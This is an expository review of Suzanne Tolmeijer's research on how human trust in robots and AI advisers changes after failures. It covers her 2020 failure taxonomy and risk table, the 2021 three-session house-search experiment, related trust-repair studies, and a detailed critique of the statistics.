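# Suzanne Tolmeijer's research on how trust in intelligent systems develops over time

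## Research on trust and machine failure up to 2020

Suzanne Tolmeijer was a doctoral researcher in informatics at the University of Zurich, where she worked on machine ethics and trust in autonomous systems. She studied how people's trust in a machine adviser changes as the adviser proves right or wrong. In her main experiment, 201 people used a house-search adviser over three sessions. It was published in 2021.

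Tolmeijer's question belongs to a field that psychologists and engineers call trust in automation. Trust here means a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how the person uses the system, such as asking for its advice or following that advice, and researchers measure it by recording behaviour. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but a driver may distrust a navigation system and follow it anyway because there is no map in the car.

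Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is. For example, a navigation system might find good routes in town but have outdated maps of the mountain roads. A driver who trusts it too much follows it up a track to a washed-out bridge, while one who trusts it too little ignores it in town and sits in traffic that its route would have avoided. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a dissertation at the University of Twente, calls these errors overtrust and undertrust. Kox adds that calibration never finishes, because a system's reliability changes with conditions such as the weather.

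### Trust during use

*Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) summarises how Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted the influences on trust into three layers in 2015. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task and the person's confidence. Learned trust relates to a particular system. Part of it consists of expectations formed before first use, and part changes during use as the person sees how the system performs.

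A machine's mistakes affect that changing part of trust, and researchers knew little about how it develops over repeated use, mainly because of how they measured trust. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most studies of the previous three decades took a "snapshot view", with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Researchers had identified more than two dozen factors that influence these scores, but a single score cannot show whether trust fell and recovered or never changed. A second reason, according to Tolmeijer and colleagues, was that few robots were in everyday use, so nobody had run long-term studies with them.

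A few groups had measured trust more often. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, put people in charge of a robot in difficult scenarios and made its autonomous mode unreliable at different points. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, as well as how often and when they switched the autonomy mode. A year later, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, tracked trust during the run itself. Early drops in reliability lowered trust, but a questionnaire after the run did not detect this. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's performance. When the robot signalled how confident it was, people changed how they divided control with it without a corresponding change in trust.

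Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, repeatedly measured users' trust in a piece of office software. Their 15 participants, postgraduates and university staff, spent 60 to 90 minutes with AutoCoder, a program that sorts segments of an interview transcript into categories. At intervals an alert asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether they trusted the program to help with the rest. One of the two groups saw the program's reasons for its choices. That group's trust rose towards the middle of the session and then fell back to its starting level, while the other group's trust declined. "I think I got a bit optimistic for the AutoCoder," one participant who saw the explanations said as trust dropped. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so a final questionnaire alone would have suggested that explanations had no effect. The case study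 was small, however, and Holliday and colleagues show how trust changed for only four people, chosen for their revealing comments.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, ran a cleaner test of how the timing of errors affects trust. They recruited 116 people and analysed the answers of 111. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label supposedly from an image classifier but actually written by an entomologist on the team. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants either had at least a year of university coursework in entomology or knew little or nothing about the subject. They rated their trust after every five photographs.

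The order of right and wrong labels changed trust only among people who knew insects. Those who saw the right labels first started with high trust and lost trust as errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this pattern in their comments. Those who saw the errors first had low trust throughout. Only 8 of these 27 reported a rise in trust, and 11 wrote that they did not trust the system at all. Novices trusted the classifier too much in either order and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not tell wrong labels from right ones.

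Two explanations would produce much the same trust curves. There may be a first-impression effect, in which early experience affects later trust more than equal experience that comes later, or errors may reduce trust more than successes increase it, whenever they occur. If people had simply tracked recent performance, they should have gained trust after a bad start about as readily as others lost it after a good one. The experts' final estimates of accuracy favour a first-impression effect, since they differed with order although everyone had seen the same labels. On the longer trust questionnaire at the end, however, the effect of order narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

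### The 2020 taxonomy

All these studies treat a failure as one sort of event, in which the machine performs badly. Tolmeijer's 2020 paper splits that event up. She and six co-authors, from fields as far apart as philosophy and logic, met at a seminar on ethics and trust at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. Tolmeijer (2020), in *Human Robot Interaction 2020*, reports that the paper received an honorable mention at that year's conference, which the pandemic had pushed online. Other researchers had already listed ways in which a robot might repair trust, but had not linked them to the kind of failure that did the damage. (The paper defines trust as willingness to rely on a robot, which runs together the attitude and the behaviour that later work measures separately.)

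The classification is based on whether the system or the user acted, whether that actor behaved as intended, and whether, in retrospect, it should have behaved that way.

In a design failure, the robot does what its makers intended, but the intention was a mistake. One example is a function that hardly anyone uses because its command is less intuitive than the designer thought. In a system failure, the robot does not do what it should. For example, it stops in the middle of a room for no reason, or breaks off a scan because the scanner malfunctions. The fault may be in the hardware or the software.

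In an expectation failure, the robot behaves as intended, and should go on doing so, but the user expected something else. The robot may do something unexpected (a commission failure), such as driving off in the middle of an interaction because its battery is low. Or it may not do something the user expected (an omission failure), such as turning to look around a room, which it has no need to do.

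User failures are things people do that they shouldn't, either by accident, like standing in the robot's way, or on purpose, like sabotaging it. They affect trust only if they lead to one of the other failures.

The categories overlap. A robot that starts turning for no visible reason defies its user's expectation, but the confusion comes from a design failure, the lack of any explanation. The authors recommend dealing first with the failure that started the chain.

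Only system failures call for a literal fix, and while the fault lasts the robot can propose another way to do the task. Tolmeijer and her colleagues list explanations and apologies as responses to design, system and expectation failures. Redesigning the interaction also helps, but mainly for future users, because they doubt that a new interface can win back someone who has already lost trust. People who make honest mistakes need training. For deliberate abuse, they suggest asking the person to justify themselves, having the robot show emotion, or calling an authority figure, but they concede that little or no research supports these strategies. One study they cite found that children in shopping malls typically kept abusing a robot until they got bored or their parents stepped in.

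The evidence was mixed even for apologies. In one emergency experiment, an apology restored trust when it came just before the person's next decision, but not when it came straight after the failure. Promises worked better than an apology at either time.

The authors also show how a robot could produce an explanation by itself. Suppose a user sends a robot to some destination and it begins by turning on the spot. The turn gives the robot a good estimate of its own position, which it needs before it can start driving. To find the reason for the turn, a program can look for the smallest set of the turn's effects whose removal makes the plan fail. Here that set contains only the position estimate, so the robot can explain that turning lets it know where it is, which it needs in order to reach the destination. Choosing an explanation that suits what a particular user already believes is much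 harder, and the authors left that problem open.

### Scoring the care-home robot

The taxonomy is also a risk table, of the kind engineers use to decide which problem to tackle first. Each failure's risk score is its probability multiplied by its impact on trust, both rated from 1 to 4. A probability of 1 means about one failure in 1,000 interactions, 2 means one in 100, 3 means one in 10, and 4 means a failure in nearly every interaction. An impact of 1 is negligible, and an impact of 4 means the user may lose trust and stop using the robot.

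The paper's worked example is a mobile robot that spent just over a year in total in a care home as part of the STRANDS project. It served as an information terminal and joined occupational therapy sessions, with no technician on site. When it was not resting or charging, people interacted with it about 3.5 times an hour. Its logs recorded 1,605 cases in which it could not get out of a navigation problem and had to ask for help, which made the failure visible to anyone nearby. This happened about once every two hours, or once every seven interactions. The closest rate on the probability scale is one in ten, which scores 3. The paper also gives the impact of these software failures a score of 3, and multiplying the two gives a risk of 9, the highest in the table.

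| Failure | Probability | Impact | Risk | Matched strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 2 | 6 | Redesign, explanation, apology |
| System, hardware | 1* | 3 | 3 | Explanation, apology, fix, alternative |
| System, software | 3* | 3 | 9 | Explanation, apology, fix, alternative |
| Expectation, commission | 2 | 4 | 8 | Explanation, apology, redesign, training |
| Expectation, omission | 3 | 2 | 6 | Explanation, apology, redesign, training |
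| User, intentional | 2* | 1 | 2 | Justification, redesign, emotion, authority figure |
| User, unintentional | 2 | 3 | 6 | Training, redesign |

The asterisks mark the three probability scores that Tolmeijer and colleagues derived from logs. The other four probabilities and all the impact scores are their own informed guesses, including the impact score of 3 that makes software failure the top risk. Some guesses had a basis. Commission failures, for example, got the maximum impact score partly because a participant interviewed at the care home complained that the robot seemed "stupid" when it would "start talking to a wall". Still, if commission failures happened in one interaction in ten instead of one in a hundred, their risk score would be 12 and they would top the list. Multiplying the scores also understates large differences in frequency. Software failures score three times as high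 as hardware failures, though on the paper's own scale they are about a hundred times as frequent. Tolmeijer and colleagues call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope case study, and it is best read as a demonstration of the method.

### Later evidence on failure types and repair

One criticism of such taxonomies is that they sort failures by cause, while the people whose trust is at stake think about consequences. For *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* (2024), Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues held four workshops in which 9 robotics experts and 16 members of the public imagined a robot that loads the dishwasher. The participants came up with 44 possible failures and mostly discussed what would happen next, such as broken plates, a hurt pet or a bill that nobody would pay. They blamed the user for only one of the 44. They blamed half of the ten worst on the company behind the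 robot, which has no row of its own in the 2020 table. The groups were small and no participant had lived with such a robot, but the criticism applies to the weakest part of the table, its guessed impact scores.

The causes of failure matter more in experiments on trust repair. Kox tested explanations and apologies in simulated military missions. In the first experiment, 66 people, mostly students, returned to base through a video-game landscape with a robot that warned of enemies. Halfway back, the robot missed one. It then admitted to every participant that its advice had been wrong. Some also heard an explanation (the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon), some an apology ("I am really sorry"), and some both.

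Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 and then recovered to 4.44. The rise was clear when the message combined regret and explanation, borderline with regret alone (p = 0.056), and not significant with explanation alone. The result is less certain than it seems, because the group that heard both had lost more trust before the message and so had more to regain. That group also still finished below the group that heard neither. The message did not affect how willing people were to follow the robot's next piece of advice.

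A second experiment used videos of a house search. An apology that combined regret with an explanation helped 64 civilians regain trust, but not 65 soldiers. Some of the soldiers said afterwards that people in the Dutch military very rarely say sorry. Attaching a percentage of certainty to each warning raised trust in both groups.

Another of the experiments bears on the taxonomy. A robot failed to warn its partner of a hazard in time, then said either that a sensor had underperformed or that it had deliberately recommended the faster route for the sake of the team. After the first explanation, trust recovered in every respect. After the second, people regained confidence in the robot's ability, but their belief in its goodwill fell further. The hazard was the same in both cases, so people do care about causes once they hear them. But a robot that makes the trade-off its designers intended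 fits the 2020 definition of an expectation failure, and explanation, one of the remedies listed in the table for such failures, did not fully repair trust here. In 2025 Kox was still calling for a systematic comparison of repair strategies across types of failure, which would be needed to support the table's right-hand column.

None of these experiments shows that the repaired trust was better calibrated. Kox's robots had no fixed rate of reliability to compare people's trust with, and if a machine apologises but still fails as often, the apology may raise trust too high. The 2020 paper cites evidence that a machine can also regain trust through a consistent run of trustworthy behaviour. It lists the effect of repeated failure on trust as an open question and calls for field studies lasting several weeks. Tolmeijer's 2021 experiment studied a smaller version of the problem, with an adviser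 whose accuracy could change from one session to the next.

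## The 2021 house-search experiment and how people used the advice

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second chance for a first impression?*, built a website for finding rented housing in Delft, the Netherlands. At the top of the page, participants read about someone moving there. Peter, for example, was a first-year student who wanted a shared room, could pay up to €300 in rent and needed an address where he could register with the municipality. The page listed 12 houses below the description, in random order. Only one met all of Peter's requirements, and participants earned a bonus of £0.25 for finding it.

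Participants could click through the houses and compare each one's details with the description. They could also press an "Ask the System for Help" button, which showed one house that supposedly met every requirement. They could then submit that house as their answer, check its details, or go back to the list.

The button displayed the right house in accurate sessions and a random pick from a fixed list of wrong houses in inaccurate ones, without using a recommendation algorithm. The researchers therefore knew exactly when the advice was right. They did not control how wrong the bad advice was, so one wrong house might fail a single requirement and another several.

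The stakes were low. The researchers described the risk as ignoring the advice and losing time on a manual search. Anyone who submitted a wrong suggestion missed the £0.25 bonus, equal to two minutes' pay at the study's rate of £7.50 an hour.

### Three sessions, eight groups

Every session had two tasks, an easy one with three requirements and a harder one with five. Nobody saw the same description twice. The sessions were two days apart, and each ended with a questionnaire about trust in the system.

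The advice was either right in both tasks of a session or wrong in both. This made eight orders possible over three sessions, and Tolmeijer and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one. Each group is named for its order, with 1 for an accurate session and 0 for an inaccurate one, so group 011 got wrong advice in the first session and right advice in the other two. The published procedure includes no message telling participants whether their answers were correct. Unless the bonus payments revealed this, they had to judge the advice by looking at the houses themselves.

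Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay. They were offered a £1 bonus for coming back, and 203 of the 255 who began finished all three sessions. The researchers excluded two for obviously unreliable participation and analysed 201, with 24 to 26 in each group. The final sample had 100 people who started with wrong advice and 101 who started with right advice, so there is little sign that a bad first session drove away the people who were quickest to lose trust. Losing them would have made the rest look more forgiving than people really are.

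The participants' average age was 27.5, and 40% had studied computer science or a related field. They came from 30 countries, but most were European. People who are older, less used to computers or risking more money might treat the same advice differently.

### Asking for advice

The experiment measured reliance by whether people opened the suggestion (pressed a button to see it) and whether they submitted it as their answer. Twenty-six people opened no suggestions in their six tasks. On average, 42% of group 000 opened the suggestion in a given task, compared with 73% of group 111.

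| Group | People | Opened, first task | Opened, last task | Opened, average | Submitted after opening, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 24 | 54% | 29% | 42% | 12% |
| 001 | 24 | 71% | 63% | 61% | 26% |
| 010 | 26 | 85% | 62% | 65% | 24% |
| 011 | 26 | 54% | 69% | 58% | 47% |
| 100 | 26 | 62% | 54% | 67% | 34% |
| 101 | 24 | 79% | 58% | 65% | 56% |
| 110 | 25 | 68% | 72% | 73% | 41% |
| 111 | 26 | 77% | 69% | 73% | 66% |

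Much of the gap between groups 000 and 111 was there from the start. In the first task, before anyone had seen any advice, 54% of group 000 asked for it, compared with 77% of group 111. With about 25 people in each group, chance can produce a difference of this size. By the last task, the shares had fallen to 29% and 69%, which widened the gap from 23 percentage points to 40.

The team's first hypothesis was that people would rely on the system more if its advice was more accurate and less if it was inaccurate. Tolmeijer and colleagues call this partially supported, because people did not always open the advice more often when it was more accurate. Group 011 had two accurate sessions and group 100 only one, yet group 011 opened the advice less often on average. The two groups' rates moved in opposite directions overall, however. Group 011's rate rose from 54% in the first task to 69% in the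 last. Group 100's rose from 62% to 85% by the end of the second session, even though the advice was wrong by then, and fell to 54% in the third.

The other exceptions are small. After an accurate first session, people were expected to open the advice at least as often at the start of the second, but the share who did fell from 79% to 71% in group 101 and from 77% to 69% in group 111, a drop of two people in each group. The paper also lists group 111's move from the second session to the third as an exception, though its figures show a small rise, from 69% to 73%, between the first tasks of those sessions.

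### Following advice

Submission followed accuracy more closely. Among people who opened a suggestion, 15% submitted it when it was wrong and 62% when it was right. In the last task, 29% of group 000 opened the suggestion and 14% of those people submitted it, so about 4% of the whole group, or one person out of 24, used the advice. In group 111, 69% opened it and 89% of those submitted it, so about 61% of the group, or 16 people out of 26, used the advice.

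This difference reflects people's checking of the suggestions as well as any trust they gained or lost over the six tasks. Submission already depended on accuracy in the first task, before the system had any track record. Depending on the group, between 0 and 12% of those who opened a wrong suggestion submitted it, compared with 35 to 44% for a right one. These people must have compared the house with the description. Anyone willing to spend a little time could check the advice this way, whereas novices in the insect experiment by Nourani and colleagues could not tell wrong labels from right ones.

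The results from Group 001 suggest the same thing. By the third session, its members had seen only wrong advice. In the next task the advice was correct, and 67% of those who opened it submitted it, compared with 35 to 44% of newcomers. If they had relied on trust alone, their bad experience should have made them less willing to submit it. They had probably got better at the task and could recognise the right house, though those who still opened the advice may also have been the more trusting members of the group.

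Past accuracy seemed to matter in the second session. Of the people who opened a wrong suggestion in that session, 30 to 44% submitted it if their first session had been accurate, compared with 0 to 20% if it had been inaccurate. The wrong houses came from the same list, so a good start probably made people check less carefully. The effect did not last into the third session, when only 11% of those in group 110 who opened a wrong suggestion submitted it, even though their first two sessions had been accurate. The paper gives no significance tests for opening or submitting, and with groups this small these comparisons are only suggestive.

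### Checking and success

Because people could check the advice, they often succeeded even when it was wrong. They found the right house in 78% of tasks in the first session, 66% in the second and 92% in the third, although about half of them received wrong suggestions in each session. Even if every mistake in the third session came from people with wrong advice, more than 80% of those people's answers were right. Participants still made significantly fewer mistakes with accurate advice in five of the six tasks.

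The dip in the second session is hard to explain. The share of people who received wrong advice hardly changed between sessions, and the researchers had randomised the order of the descriptions. People submitted more wrong suggestions in that session, but this accounts for less than half of the dip.

A later experiment suggests that checking the advice is common in this kind of task. *To Trust or Not To Trust* (Gupta, Basu and colleagues, 2022) reports a nearly identical house search with 240 people and a single session, run by a team that included three of the 2021 researchers. Everyone saw a recommendation after entering their requirements. On the web version, participants picked about 75% of their submitted houses by hand. Even when the system was accurate, they looked through the full list in 72% of cases. They found the right house 63% of the time with the accurate system and 53% of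 the time with the deliberately inaccurate one, a modest difference.

Other participants used a chatbot for the same search. They reported more trust and looked through the full list less often, in 38% of cases when the system was accurate and 65% when it was not. Their success rate was 65% with the accurate system and 42% with the inaccurate one, so wrong advice reduced success more where people checked less.

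Gupta and colleagues suggest that picking houses by hand may be a sign of distrust, but it could also be a habit that has little to do with trust. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day, and two-thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it. Pyae found no detectable relationship between how much they trusted the chatbot's answers and how much they checked (r = 0.01). Most respondents were students, the survey asked only one question on each point, and it could have missed a weak relationship. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every check in the house search as a sign of distrust.

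### Why unused right advice is not always under-reliance

After opening a correct suggestion, 62% of people submitted it and 38% did not. Whether the 38% under-relied on the advice, meaning they failed to use advice that would have helped, depends on what they would have answered without it and what they answered in the end.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two ways of counting under-reliance. The older one counts everyone who gets correct advice and still gives a wrong answer. The newer one, which dates from 2023, counts these people only if their answer was also wrong before they saw the advice. To apply it, researchers need to ask for an answer first, then show the advice and let the person revise. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 did this.

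The house search did not record what answer, if any, participants had in mind before they saw the advice. One participant might have pressed the button before looking at any houses, and another might have pressed it for a second opinion after finding the right one. This makes the 62% ambiguous as well. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's own answer already matched the advice.

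The older way of counting does not fit the 38% either, because some of these people must have answered correctly. The published percentages are precise enough to convert back into counts. In the third session, participants opened a right suggestion 130 times and submitted it 98 times, which leaves 32 cases. A success rate of 92% over 402 tasks allows for at most 34 wrong answers, and 12 of those were wrong suggestions that people submitted. At most 22 of the 32 cases can therefore have ended in a wrong answer. In the other ten or more, people gave the right house as their answer, the same one the system had suggested.

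The most likely explanation is that the paper counts a submission only when someone used the button next to the suggestion. These people may have checked the other houses on the list, agreed with the system and submitted the house from there, or they may have ignored the suggestion and found the house on their own. If people also submitted wrong suggestions from the list, the 15% is too low as well.

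Records of what people did between seeing a suggestion and answering could help settle this, but they are rare in research on AI advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured whether people doubted an answer or checked it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recommend tracking checks, for example by logging which sources people click on. The house-search site logged participants' actions, and Tolmeijer and colleagues published their data, so it may be possible to find out how many of the 38% had looked at the suggested house before choosing another route.

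## What the 2021 trust scores show about first impressions and recovery

Each session ended with a standard trust questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, for example that the system is dependable, and five express distrust. Tolmeijer and colleagues reversed the distrust ratings, so that a 7 became a 1, and averaged all 12 ratings into one trust score per session.

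This way of scoring assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. They had 1,485 people watch videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that worked well or badly, then fill in the same questionnaire. A single score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although the two were strongly related (r = −0.70). A single score can also hide mixed feelings. Someone who answers 4 to every statement gets a 4, while someone who answers 6 to every statement, reporting high trust and high distrust, gets 4.33. In the house search, correct advice after a bad session may have restored people's trust without removing their distrust, and the combined score would not show this.

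The researchers left out the trust scores of the 26 people who never opened a suggestion, because ratings of a system they had not used would be meaningless. This should not have favoured any group, since these people never saw whether the advice was right. That leaves 175 people, but the main analysis has 146 degrees of freedom, which with eight groups suggests that it covers only 154 people, or about 19 per group. Tolmeijer and colleagues do not explain why the other 21 are missing. If they were left out because they skipped the system for a whole session, this could distort the comparison, since bad advice made people less likely to press the button. The team's power calculation assumed more than 24 people per group, so the analysis was more likely to miss real differences than they had planned.

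The group codes also only roughly describe what each person experienced. In each group, between 15% and 46% of people did not open the suggestion in the first task. Someone in group 100 who first opened a suggestion in the second session got a bad first impression instead of a good one.

### Differences between the groups

Trust depended strongly on the order of right and wrong advice. People's group accounted for 47% of the variation in their average trust over the three sessions (F(7,146) = 18.456, p < 0.0001, partial eta squared = 0.470). Trust also changed differently between sessions depending on the group (a strong interaction between group and session, F(14,292) = 19.910, p < 0.0001, partial eta squared = 0.488).

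Session number alone had no significant effect on trust (F(2,292) = 0.127, p = 0.881). Earlier studies summarised in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* had found that errors reduce trust more than successes increase it. Half the groups received wrong advice in each session, so a strong imbalance of this kind should have lowered average trust from one session to the next. The scores showed no sign of such a decline, although trust may already have dropped before the first questionnaire.

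Tolmeijer and colleagues tested six hypotheses about trust:

| Hypothesis | Main result | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| H2: consistently wrong advice lowers trust more than inconsistent advice | 000 scored significantly below 100, but not below 010 or 001 | Partially supported |
| H3: consistently right advice leads to higher trust | 111 scored above 110, 101 and 011 | Supported |
| H4: wrong advice does more harm in earlier sessions | 100 scored above 001, but five other comparisons showed no significant difference | Supported |
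| H5: trust falls when a wrong session follows a right one | Trust fell in 010, 100, 101 and 110 | Supported |
| H6: trust does not recover after a wrong first session, even if later advice is right | Trust rose twice in 011 | Not supported |
| H7: personal characteristics influence trust | Age and affinity for technology had small effects | Partially supported |

A single accurate session seemed to help only if it came first, which suggests a first-impression effect. Averaged over all three sessions, trust was higher in group 100 than in group 001 (p = 0.013), and group 010 did not differ significantly from either. Group 000, which never received right advice, scored lower than group 100 (p = 0.027) and about the same as group 001 (p = 0.960). It did not differ significantly from group 010 (p = 0.269).

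The order of sessions made no significant difference among the groups with two accurate sessions (110, 101 and 011; p-values from 0.114 to 0.797). Tolmeijer and colleagues wonder whether being right most of the time matters more than the first impression, and call for further research.

The contrast between the two sets of groups may be due to chance in small samples. A significant result in one comparison and a non-significant result in another do not show that the effects differ. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) illustrates this with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would read as no evidence and strong evidence. If they came from two identical experiments, the results would be only about 1.1 standard errors apart, a difference that could easily occur by chance.

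Still, only one of the six comparisons relevant to hypothesis 4 was significant. "Partially supported" would have been a fairer verdict, and the researchers gave that verdict to hypothesis 2 when one of its three comparisons was significant.

### Carry-over without a first-impression effect

A bigger problem with the comparison between groups 100 and 001 is that it uses trust averaged over all three sessions. Correct advice in the first session can raise the scores on all three questionnaires, but correct advice in the third session can raise only the last score. Group 100 could therefore have the higher average just because trust carried over from one session to the next, even if early experience had no special weight.

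A simple model shows how large this advantage could be. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) predict a person's trust from two running totals. Each success adds a fixed amount to the first, and each failure adds a fixed amount, usually a larger one, to the second. Predicted trust is the first total divided by the sum of both, so it lies between 0 and 1. The totals can start above zero because people may begin with some trust or distrust. Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with simulated drones, and its predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on this scale.

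If both totals start at zero and successes and failures count equally, trust is the share of sessions so far in which the advice was right. The table applies this version to the eight groups. Its numbers are predictions, not measured trust scores, and the calculation is not in the 2021 paper.

| Group | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Three-session average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
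| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 010 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 011 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the model, groups 100 and 001 both end at 0.33, but their three-session averages are 0.61 and 0.11. The model also predicts that group 000 will differ most from group 100 and least from group 001, which matches the order of the published p-values. So carry-over would produce the results for the groups with at most one accurate session even without a first-impression effect.

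The system's performance in one session seems to have affected people's trust in later sessions, even after gaps of two days. If people had judged each session separately, groups 100 and 001 would have had the same average, but their averages differed.

The model fails for the groups with two accurate sessions. It predicts a gap of 0.50 between groups 110 and 011, the same as it predicts between 100 and 001, but the experiment found no significant difference between 110 and 011. Giving failures more weight does not help. Counting a failure twice as much as a success widens the predicted gap between 110 and 011 to 0.56 and narrows the one between 100 and 001 to 0.44.

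The model also predicts that group 110 would score only 0.11 below group 111, yet the difference between the two groups was significant. One bad session at the end seems to have lowered trust more than a running average would predict. If so, people gave extra weight to their latest experience, which is the opposite of a first-impression effect.

Trust after the final session would be a better test, because by then groups 100 and 001 had received the same amount of right and wrong advice. In Guo and Yang's model, the two groups would end with equal trust whatever the weights, because trust depends only on the number of successes and failures. If group 100 ended with higher trust, that would be evidence of a first-impression effect. If group 001 did, recent experience probably counted for more.

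Tolmeijer and colleagues plot the scores for each session, but they compare the groups statistically only on the three-session averages. Anyone with their published data could test the differences between groups in each session. The changes they report within groups give little reason to expect higher trust scores in group 100. Its trust fell significantly after the first session and drifted lower after the third, when group 001 had just received its only correct advice.

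In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran a similar final-session test with 354 people, who checked a fictitious program's attempts to locate faces in blurred photographs. In the first session, the program was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The second session was the same for every group, and the program was right 60% of the time. The groups' final ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness were almost the same (p = 0.821). However, the researchers had told participants that the program was updated between sessions, which may have encouraged them to judge it afresh.

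### Losing and regaining trust

Trust fell significantly whenever a wrong session followed a right one, which happened in the second session for groups 100 and 101 and in the third for groups 010 and 110. Group 110 lost trust even though it had received right advice in four tasks by then. It is harder to tell how much a given error reduces trust, because some of the wrong houses failed more requirements than others.

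Group 011's trust rose significantly from the first session to the second, and again from the second to the third, although Tolmeijer and colleagues had expected the group not to recover from its bad start. They conclude that trust can recover from an early mistake if the system is then consistently right. The system offered no apology or explanation, so better advice was apparently enough for trust to recover.

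This is hard to reconcile with another remark in the same paper, that missing the chance to make a good first impression makes later recovery "futile". The remark rests partly on a comparison between groups 011 and 100, whose average trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.325) although group 011 had received correct advice twice as often. But the average includes group 011's low score after the first session, which later recovery could not change. The running average predicts a higher average score for group 100 (0.61 against 0.39), although it also predicts that group 011 ends with twice as much trust. The rise in trust within group 011 is better evidence about recovery, and it contradicts the claim that recovery is futile.

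It is unclear whether group 011's trust recovered fully. Its members first completed the trust questionnaire after the first session, when they had already received wrong advice, so there is no earlier score to compare with their later ones.

Group 101 provides a more direct test because the researchers measured its trust before the failure, after it, and after the advice was correct again. Trust fell significantly in the second session. By the end of the third, it was slightly below its first-session level, but the difference was not significant. The group had probably regained much of its lost trust, though with so few people the statistical test could have missed a sizeable remaining gap.

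Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that group 011's trust rose twice because the system seemed to be learning, and that people forgive early mistakes when a system improves. They cite Holliday and colleagues' study of a program that helped people categorise interview transcripts, but trust in that program rose only temporarily. The housing site was not presented as a learning system, and none of the questionnaires covered whether people thought it was one.

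The second rise can also be explained without assuming that participants believed the system was learning. In the running average, group 011 goes from 0 to 0.50 to 0.67 because each right session improves the system's overall record. Comparing the final trust of groups 011 and 101 would help separate the two explanations. Both groups had two right sessions, including the last, but only group 011 saw a bad system become consistently good. If the impression of learning matters, group 011 should end with more trust.

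The paper's practical advice stresses the "(appearance of) system improvement". A system that appears to be learning may regain trust, but that trust is calibrated only if the system has really improved. The experiment could not test calibration directly, because a score of 5 out of 7 on the questionnaire does not correspond to any particular accuracy.

### How quickly trust changed

The paper also describes trust as developing slowly, based on small changes that went in the expected direction but were not significant. For example, trust drifted down in group 000, and in every group with two wrong sessions it was lower after the second. Trust drifted up only when two right sessions came in a row.

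These trends are hard to square with the paper's clearest results, in which a single bad session of just two tasks significantly lowered four groups' trust. It might be more accurate to say that trust changed quickly when the quality of the advice changed and moved little when it stayed the same. Even that is uncertain, because three sessions are too few to show whether the small drifts would add up over months or level off. Guo and Yang's model predicts that they would level off, since each new success or failure makes less difference to a long record.

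### Differences between people

Age (p = 0.006) and affinity for technology (p = 0.012) had significant effects on trust. The researchers used nine questions to measure affinity for technology, which is a person's tendency to engage actively with technology. Both effects were small, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.21 on the seven-point trust scale. Gender, country of origin, level of education and a background in computer science had no significant effect.

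The published figures do not show whether older people trusted the system more or less. The researchers treated age and other characteristics as random effects, which estimate how much trust varies between people of different ages but not in which direction. They advise designers to try other ways of regaining trust, especially with users who are younger or have less affinity for technology, which implies a direction that these figures do not establish.

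Propensity to trust, a person's general tendency to trust others, had no significant effect either. This is surprising because that tendency should be part of the dispositional trust people bring to any system. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that their questionnaire measured trust in other people, which may have little to do with trust in a website that does not seem human. Participants' origin also made no difference, possibly because most of them were European.

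People may also differ in how their trust changes, not just in how much they trust a system overall. Guo and Yang found three patterns among their 39 participants, which they named the Bayesian decision maker, the oscillator and the disbeliever. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also sorted people into three types, based on their trust in an automated threat detector, and built a model to predict a person's type. If the house-search groups included a mix of types, their averages may describe few of their members well. Three ratings per person are too few to check this, whereas Guo and Yang had 100 from each participant.

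## Later experiments on early errors and calibrated trust, 2022 to 2026

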